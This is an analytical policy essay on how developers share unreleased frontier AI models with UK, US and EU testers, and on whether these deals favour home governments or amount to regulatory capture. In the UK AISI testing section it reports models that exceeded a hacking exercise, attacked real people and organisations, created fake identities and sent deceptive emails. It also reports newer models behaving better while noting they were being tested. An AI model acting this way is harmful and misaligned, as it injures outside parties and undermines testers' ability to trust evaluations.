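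If the report is right, the White House dropped the policy within three weeks of it becoming public, which makes it hard to believe that American security depended on the policy. The reversal allows developers to share models with Britain but does not require them to. Since then, the September request has no longer justified withholding a model from UK AISI.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has far more formal power than Britain. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information from developers. If the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). These powers took effect on 2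 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover and, in serious cases, withdrawal of a model from the market.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. Britain had to give up on getting weights in 2023 and could only negotiate over logging.

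RUSI prefers the European approach to the American one in one important respect. The EU has published its powers, so a developer can read in advance what officials may ask for, whereas the United States applies a classified threshold.

The AI Office's powers, however, may not cover early access at all. The text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model. A developer could therefore argue that it has no obligations to the AI Office until launch. A model released only to American partners may not be on the European market at all, so the developer might have no obligations even after release.

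In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations during tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that lawyers believed the exemption put such testing outside the Act's scope. If they are right, the EU's powers begin too late to cover the kind of accident that most worried European officials that summer.

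The AI Office is also short of people. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The European Commission (2026) does not expect a new capacity for evaluating models to be working until 2027. The EU's weak testing skill is therefore a fair reason for putting it behind Britain, at least for now.

### What the EU got

The EU spent about five months trying to get a Mythos model. The Commission had asked for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. At the hearing, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed that the office's talks with the company had not produced access. Thirty members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission, calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,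 to be given access.

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer it access to OpenAI's own new cyber model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May but did not yet know which of its bodies would receive the model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Parliament Magazine reported that OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office itself. If so, OpenAI volunteered a model to a regulator nearly three months before that regulator could demand one. OpenAI may have objected less than other developers to giving a regulator access, or thought the contrast with Anthropic was worth the risk.

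Anthropic changed its position at the end of May. Commission officials had planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for network defenders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) noted that no EU agency had previously had access to Mythos.

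The two sides still had to agree on terms, and each had security concerns about the other. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that they were discussing how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. Heise relayed a concern about how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems once European bodies used its model.

American export restrictions followed in June. On 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended, the Commission said the invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* describes how members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee later that month about Europe's reliance on American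 AI.

On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* that ENISA got access three months after the first partners. ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

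Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had meanwhile given ENISA access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. ENISA received Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | First release | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Tested it | ENISA invited at the end of May |
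| Mythos 5 | June 2026, to selected partners | Tested it before launch | ENISA testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to American organisations | Not given it before release | ENISA without it on 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Tested it in the week of release | ENISA got it about a week after release |

ENISA received Astra after its launch. It received Mythos 5 before the general public but well after other partners. Techzine counted NATO among the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's programme, so the group was not very exclusive by the time ENISA joined.

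#### Why Europe waited

Both companies were dealing with the same EU institutions under the same law. If ENISA was secure and skilled enough to receive Astra within a week, doubts about its security or skill can't fully explain why it waited months for Mythos 5. The versions may have differed, though. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and a model with fewer safeguards would justify more caution.

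American policy can't explain the whole delay either. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the export restrictions didn't begin until 12 June. The company therefore chose to make the Europeans wait through April and May, even if Washington later added to the delay.

The prospect of legal power may have helped the EU get access. In May the Commission's spokesman said that the Commission would obtain Mythos if necessary once the AI Office's powers began in August. Anthropic offered access before the powers began and provided it afterwards. It may have preferred to agree terms before anyone could impose them, but the political pressure and OpenAI's rival offer could also have prompted the offer.

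Anthropic's choice of ENISA fits the idea that developers avoid regulators, since ENISA cannot fine them under the AI Act. But ENISA also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so choosing it only partly protects Anthropic from regulators.

In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews. The office acted properly, because a regulator that accepted whatever companies chose to send would serve the public badly. But a developer might still worry, since it can't count on a voluntary disclosure ending the matter.

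The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) objected that ENISA had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" to see a threat to Europe's infrastructure. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself. Better testers would remove one excuse for giving Europe access last, but the office would still need a model to test, and the research exemption might keep it from getting one before launch.

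### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

A developer may also have to decide whom to tell when its unreleased models make a discovery. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

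There were good reasons to tell the American government first. NIST sets cryptographic standards that software companies follow around the world, and the NSA employs some of the world's best codebreakers. An impartial developer that needed to check a discovery and get a standard replaced might well have started there. Telling fewer people also reduces the chance that somebody leaks the method before the repairs are done. But the US government also has more legal power over the companies than any other government does, so the order of disclosure doesn't show which of these considerations decided it.

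According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the US government then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. A close ally got information that concerned its own networks through American officials. When disclosure works this way, how soon a foreign government is told depends on its relations with Washington as well as on any choice the developer makes.

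Being briefed second probably did Britain little harm this time. The companies and the British agency saw no immediate threat, and replacing cryptography across a country takes so long that two days make little difference. If a model had found a flaw that attackers could use immediately, the same delay could have been disastrous.

### The argument for favouritism

The charge that a developer has unfairly favoured its home government rests on four premises:

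1. The model's risks cross borders.
2. The other government can test the model about as well as the home government can.
3. Giving it access adds little danger.
4. The developer is free to give it access.

If all four are true, a developer has no obvious justification for showing the model only to its own government. It may, for example, want to avoid a regulator, but that doesn't justify leaving foreigners less protected.

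#### Do the risks cross borders?

Criminals can use an American model to attack a hospital in Manchester, so the first premise is usually true. The best objection is that a developer can limit who has the model. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, which left people in Britain much less exposed to its misuse than a public release would have.

That reduces the risk in other countries as well as in the United States. British companies run much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that a partner finds in it affects both countries. Anthropic also planned to offer the model to foreign partners. The objection doesn't apply to a model that goes on general sale worldwide.

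#### Can the other government test as well?

UK AISI's funding and record suggest that it can test most things at least as well as CAISI. The main exception is testing that requires secret American knowledge, but Britain has its own nuclear weapons and intelligence services, so it almost certainly has some ability there too.

The premise is much weaker for the EU, whose evaluation capacity won't be ready until 2027. A developer with limited staff could reasonably spend its time on testers who will find more. But agencies learn by testing, and if developers give models only to experienced testers, the others won't catch up. That is a reason to give the EU some access now, even if the developer spends less time on it.

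#### Does sharing add little danger?

The strongest objection to adding more testers is that each one is another place where an accident like the one at UK AISI could happen. The institute set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

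The accident supports stricter testing rules, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. But it is a poor reason to prefer American testers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems that summer, during the companies' own tests, and nobody concluded that American developers should stop testing.

The number of recipients matters more. Suppose each government with access has a 1% chance of leaking something serious. Giving access to Britain as well as the United States raises the chance of a leak from 1% to about 2%. Also giving separate access to all 27 EU countries would raise it to about 25%. So the premise can hold for one careful ally but not for a general right of access, and a single EU testing body would be much easier to defend than 27 national ones.

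#### Is the developer free to share?

No known law stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from showing UK AISI a model in September 2026. But the White House had asked them not to, three months after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models. A company could reasonably doubt that it could safely refuse. This is the best objection to blaming the developers for what they did in September, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's dealings with Europe in April and May, before the export restrictions.

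### Whose favour it was

In the dispute over Britain, the first three premises were largely true and the fourth was doubtful. Britain had a competent tester and a stake in the risks, and developers had been sharing models with it for years. The favouritism came mainly from the American government. Anthropic may share responsibility for Mythos 5.1, depending on whether the request came before or after the company decided to withhold the model.

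Anthropic was more responsible for its delay in giving the EU access, but the delay was also easier to defend. The EU had less capable testers, and nobody had settled how its agencies would keep the model secure. However, OpenAI found a way to share its models sooner, which weakens the case for the delay. Even so, favouring American interests is only one possible explanation, since Anthropic let Britain, also a foreign government, test the same family of models.

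A government can reasonably put its own citizens first to some extent. American officials answer to American voters, and few people would blame them for repairing American hospitals' software before anyone else's. But their duty to those voters justifies delaying British testers' access only if the delay helps Americans, and the administration never publicly explained how it would. A developer with customers in both countries has less excuse for ranking them by nationality, because it owes care to everyone its product might harm.

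Developers could resist such pressure, but an informal request is awkward to fight. RUSI points to Microsoft's pledge to European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. The September request, however, came with no published order or legal reasoning for a judge to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic could still have declined it, or told their British partners and the public why the models had not arrived. Instead, the public learned of the request from Politico, and both companies declined to comment.

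## Whether the deals amount to regulatory capture

Developers and officials have settled most of the terms of early access in private, so outsiders have some reason to suspect that one side is using the other. The usual suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This is hard to prove, partly because people mean different things by the term.

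### What counts as capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account, argues that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, often by keeping newcomers out. They succeed because a few established companies each have a lot to gain, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. Suppose a testing rule shuts out start-ups, earning three big developers an extra $100 million each and costing 300 million Americans $2 each. The public loses $600 million, twice what the companies gain, but hiring a lobbyist would cost any one person far more than the $2 at stake.

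Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars had been diagnosing capture on too little evidence. Under their stricter test, the accuser has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's actions caused at least part of the move. Lobbying that changes nothing isn't capture, and neither is a policy that pleases companies but that officials adopted for their own reasons.

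Causation is especially hard to show in American AI policy, because the Trump administration and the developers often want the same thing. An official who worries about losing to China may leave developers alone without being asked.

The best study of how capture might happen in AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, predates the American testing agreements. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society about how the industry was influencing American policy. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as lobbying and private meetings) in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9.

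Agenda-setting means deciding which problems and solutions officials think about. A company can do this by announcing a voluntary safety practice that legislators then use as their starting point. Information management mostly means withholding what officials would need to know. Early access should reduce this withholding because testers can see for themselves what a model does, but they see only the version the developer gives them.

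Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American policy. Most also feared weak or absent rules more than the barriers to competitors that Stigler described, and only three discussed companies using policy against their rivals. Wei and colleagues interviewed only 17 experts and did not choose them at random, so their study can't measure how common any of this is and is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture.

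### The charge

The charge of regulatory capture in early access is that testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and that this dependence softens the testers' findings or the rules officials write. The charge is also that large developers help shape the criteria for testing, and that rivals and the public lose as a result.

The charge of regulatory capture could hold even if some of these premises were false. Softened findings would harm the public even if no company had influenced the criteria, and criteria written by big companies could harm small ones even if the testers were not afraid to report what they found. But the charge does require that someone was harmed and, under Carpenter and Moss's test, that developers caused the harm.

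### How much testers depend on developers

UK AISI depends on developers' consent, as its chief scientist has admitted, and so does CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute defines CAISI's responsibilities, including its management of the voluntary agreements. Other parts of the American government can pressure a developer, as the export restrictions of June 2026 showed, but CAISI itself can't order anyone to hand over a model.

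The American testers have also needed the industry's political support. In early 2025 the institute was preparing for cuts by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, and most of its staff were on probation and easy to dismiss. According to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), it survived partly because Congress objected and partly because the technology industry generally supported it. By then Musk's company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute, more than a year before NIST announced xAI's testing agreement. It is unclear whether the earlier deal covered unreleased models. Either way, Musk had a serious conflict of interest, because he was in a position to cut the budget of an office that was supposed to work with his company.

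OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That would be odd if it wanted a weak tester, though a developer may prefer a well-funded laboratory over a regulator with the power to block releases. Either way, an agency that survives partly because of support from the companies it tests will find it awkward to offend them.

#### People who change sides

Staff have moved both ways between the developers and the government institutes. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. A tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to antagonize it. But developers also hire people who are good at finding flaws in models, so an ambitious tester might look harder for them.

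Having worked at an AI developer isn't always an advantage in Washington. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the administration dropped its plan for a former Anthropic researcher to direct CAISI. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court, which may have counted against the candidate.

The experts in the 2024 study disagreed about how much such moves mattered. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible specialists were independent of the industry. For the same reason, a government that refused to hire anyone who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have trouble finding people who could test those companies' models. The moves are evidence that testers are close to developers, but they don't show that any tester has favored a former or future employer.

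### Whether dependence has softened the findings

UK AISI's record in 2026 is the best evidence against regulatory capture. In August the institute disclosed that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The disclosure embarrassed both companies and the institute itself.

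The institute followed this with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), which was worse for Anthropic. The institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which counts against the explanation a developer would naturally prefer, that it had mistaken a real target for a simulated one. When asked separately, it often recognised that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real situations.

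On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The paper is weaker evidence of independence than the October report, because it supports OpenAI's own rating of the models' cyber abilities as "Critical" and will impress some customers. But the institute also volunteered that a setup error had given the models extra starting access and that nobody was defending the network, details that a tester wanting to please a developer could have left out.

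The institute ran the December tests with OpenAI's safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation, so OpenAI evidently hadn't cut off the testers for disclosing what GPT-5.6 Sol did in July. This suggests that a tester can publish bad news and keep its access, at least if it is as good as UK AISI. Still, outsiders can judge only the findings the institute published, and OpenAI has confirmed that some results stay confidential.

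#### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI's record looks much worse. In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI could still evaluate models and share the results within the government.

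After the halt, NIST still published the two institutes' assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Americans could therefore read their government's findings about the hacking abilities of a Chinese model but not of American ones. This benefits American developers. It may also benefit security, since a public account of what an American model can do might help attackers choose their tools, but the British have published such accounts without giving away methods.

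Nobody has produced evidence that a developer asked for the halt. A week earlier, OpenAI had published its blueprint for a stronger CAISI, under which developers would have to publish the centre's findings. A quarrel within the government better explains the halt. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

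Whatever the centre's original reason for not publishing, it has become less convincing. Officials finished the order's testing framework in August, but the Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing. Two former officials cited in the story, which ABC News carried, said the centre's staff had also been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or tone down findings in deference to the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and money.

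*White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 November that Cairncross had since lost his job. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration had put Jay Clayton, its intelligence chief, in temporary charge of ONCD. Clayton could let CAISI publish again, though intelligence officials are not known for favoring publication.

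### Who shaped the testing framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials went over the framework with developers the next day. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

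Accounts of the guest list differ. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. Both may be right, because Axios described more than one meeting that day.

It matters more whether those companies could still change the document. Forlini described it as a draft under review, but the White House had already called it final. If it was still a draft, companies that commented on it were helping to write the rules rather than just learning them. The better evidence of influence comes from before August. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they worked with officials on the June order's approach or its framework. Smaller developers have not described any comparable work.

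Large developers therefore had an unusual opportunity to shape the criteria, but it is harder to tell how they used it. Nolan reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them, and that various officials, rather than a single agency, would share the work.

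Some of these terms suit developers. If officials see only a nearly finished model, they learn little about how the company built it and have less time to get anything changed. But a nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what the public will get.

Other terms look like the opposite of what developers wanted, which seems to count against regulatory capture. OpenAI wanted a single point of contact and a predictable process, but got various officials and undefined terms. The framework also limits employees' access to a model under review, and Nolan took this to include the developer's own staff. That could hurt a company that relies on its newest model to write code, though it might also prevent accidents like July's break-in at Hugging Face.

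The framework's text and drafts would help settle the matter, but the White House has kept them private. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Around the end of October, ONCD refused to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

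Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling". Keeping the exact cyber tests secret is easy to defend, since an attacker who knew them could learn what the government can't detect, and a developer could train its model to pass them. But this doesn't explain why the government can't publish its definition of a state-of-the-art model or the names of the companies it consulted. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are good. Without that information, outsiders can't rule out capture, so the secrecy also hurts any developer that behaved well.

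### Whether rivals and the public lose

The framework mainly burdens the big developers, whereas Stigler's theory predicts that they would use it to burden their competitors. The reported criteria cover only the most capable closed models, so a start-up with a weaker model has nothing to submit. The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggested that the administration exempted open models to help the United States compete with China. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary scheme for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders could benefit, because they would face fewer obstacles.

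Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that the framework might push customers towards closed models that looked "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model at all. Their concern is reasonable. If a hospital were choosing between a closed model that officials had reviewed and an equally safe open one, its lawyers would probably prefer the reviewed model, and the open developer couldn't reassure them if nobody would review its product. The harm comes from unequal access to testing. No published sales figures show whether buyers have behaved this way.

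This would be a mild form of the barrier Stigler described, and nobody has shown that the leading developers asked for it. Meta and Nvidia, which attended the August meeting, also make open models. The exemption spares open models a review, but it may also leave them without the approval that competitors get.

The exemption matters to the public because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which makes testing before release especially useful. But including open models wouldn't have brought Moonshot or DeepSeek under a voluntary American scheme. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), an analyst named Hoefer said that the framework is a way to cooperate before release, and that restrictions on Chinese models are a separate fight. Officials had considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches.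 The exemption therefore harms the public mainly by leaving American open models unreviewed.

The lists of trusted partners could also put customers who are left off them at a disadvantage. A security firm that can use a powerful model a month early can repair its clients' software before its competitors know what to repair. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and described widespread confusion about it. Secret criteria would make it hard to notice if officials favoured well-connected firms.

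The public's clearest loss is information. Since June, Americans have learned less about what their government knows about American models, even though the models have become more dangerous. ARI argued that the framework, as a rulebook for protecting the public, doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Customers can't avoid weaknesses that officials keep secret, and legislators can't easily write good laws about tests they haven't seen.

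### Measured against the stricter test

On the public record, the case for capture looks strongest for the White House's decision to drop mandatory testing from its draft of the June order. That decision moved policy towards what developers wanted. In May, Axios reported that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

| Decision in 2026 | Did policy move away from the public interest? | What developers are known to have done |
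|---|---|---|
| The White House replaced a draft requiring 90 days of testing with voluntary access for up to 30 | Possibly | Cooperated, partly to avoid stricter measures |
| Officials stopped CAISI's public reports | Yes | Nothing to cause it, and OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI |
| The White House kept the framework private | Yes | Helped with its content, but are not known to have asked for secrecy |
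| Officials left open-weight models out of the review | Disputed | Nothing, though Meta and Nvidia make such models and attended the meeting |

Even the dropped draft doesn't quite meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Ninety days of compulsory testing might have caught more flaws, but it would also have delayed useful tools for hospitals and network defenders, so anyone alleging capture would need to show that the longer period was better for the public. Officials had also fought over the draft among themselves, and no published evidence shows that a company changed their minds, though internal emails might.

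Defenders of the agreements have a more basic reply, that a voluntary arrangement leaves no rule to capture. This is a good answer to anyone who calls CAISI a captured regulator, because CAISI isn't a regulator. But a company can also benefit from preventing a rule, and Wei and colleagues count the absence of regulation as a possible result of capture. The reply also weakened after June, when developers began to treat official requests like rules.

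If developers were trying to use early access to prevent AI laws in the United States, they have had limited success. Three large states have passed such laws, and OpenAI's attempt to exchange access for relief from state law mostly failed. Wei and colleagues also warned that it can be premature to call a policy captured while it is still being debated, and that some companies make the accusation because it suits their interests.

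Testers do depend on developers, so the first premise of the charge holds. The second premise is mostly false in Britain, and in America the silence has come from the White House. Large developers had a privileged role in shaping the framework, but it is unclear what they gained from it. The public has lost information, and smaller developers have plausibly lost out too, though this is unproven. The deals therefore create a serious risk of regulatory capture, but the evidence does not show that it has happened.

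### The reverse charge

In a RUSI commentary on access to frontier models, Louise Marie Hurel, writing in a personal capacity, considers capture a greater risk for the developers than for the government. Without shared standards for access, each company negotiates alone with Washington, and officials can shape what it sells.

Negotiating alone puts a developer at a disadvantage. If all five developers with CAISI agreements refused an unreasonable request together, officials would have to punish most of the American frontier industry, which would also hurt the agencies that use its products. If only one refuses, officials can make an example of it while the others take its customers. Hurel thought a shared standard would make the pressure easier to resist, though it would not remove it.

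Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave her argument considerable support. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic apparently withheld models from British testers after another request. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argued that if developers need official approval for their lists of partners, the government has gained control over the distribution of frontier AI without legislation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" operating in private. The White House's denial that it approves releases is hard to reconcile with the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

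"Capture" is a stretch here, because governments are supposed to have power over companies. People don't say that aviation regulators have captured Boeing when they ground an aircraft. The complaint makes more sense if officials use informal power for ends that the public hasn't approved, or that they won't explain. The September request about Britain fits that description well. Asking for a short delay to a powerful hacking tool fits it less well, although a published procedure would have been better.

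Both charges can be true, because officials can coerce developers over who gets a model and still protect them from embarrassing reports. A company under pressure may become more useful to officials as an ally. Officials who depend on a few companies for AI they consider vital to national security also won't want to hurt those companies too badly. Private bargaining makes both kinds of abuse easier because outsiders can't compare the terms.

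### Safeguards

Publishing the criteria would do most to weaken the premise that large developers shape the rules. The government could publish the definitions, the reasons that can trigger a review, and the requirements for a trusted partner, while keeping the test questions and the exact cyber threshold classified. Smaller developers could then object to a definition that favoured a rival. Hurel anticipated the objection that standards take too long to write, and proposed agreeing on minimum disclosure first and formal standards later. She also asked whether 30 days was the minimum time a cyber review needs or just the period officials had managed to negotiate, a question the government would have to answer if it published its reasons.

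Equal terms would protect smaller developers. Any company whose model met the criteria would get the same length of review and the same way to challenge a decision, and open-weight developers could ask for a test. Equal terms would also weaken the opposite charge, that governments use the deals to pressure companies, because officials could no longer quietly impose a harsher deal on a company that had annoyed them. CAISI would need a larger budget to offer everyone a proper test.

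Giving CAISI a right to publish would address the fear of softened findings. It could, for example, release a summary of every pre-release test 60 days after the model's launch. The developer could ask CAISI to remove details that would help an attacker, but not its conclusions. Anthropic already accepts similar terms with METR, so it would have trouble arguing that these are unworkable. The right would have to bind the White House as well as the companies, because White House officials stopped the reports in June. Congress could do that by passing a law, but a new clause in CAISI's agreements with developers would not be enough.

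Independent funding would reduce the testers' need for political support from the industry. If Congress funded CAISI through a levy on developers, it would have to set the rate itself, or the testers would have to negotiate their funding with the companies they examine. Better pay would also help CAISI keep staff whom developers want to hire.

More money alone wouldn't end the dependence on developers for access. UK AISI is far better funded than CAISI and still needs developers' permission to test an unreleased model. Transformer similarly argued that CAISI might lack the authority to do its job even with a budget as large as UK AISI's. Only a legal right to test would remove developers' power to refuse. But developers might then volunteer less of the informal help, such as weekly meetings and early prototypes, that made the 2025 tests so productive.
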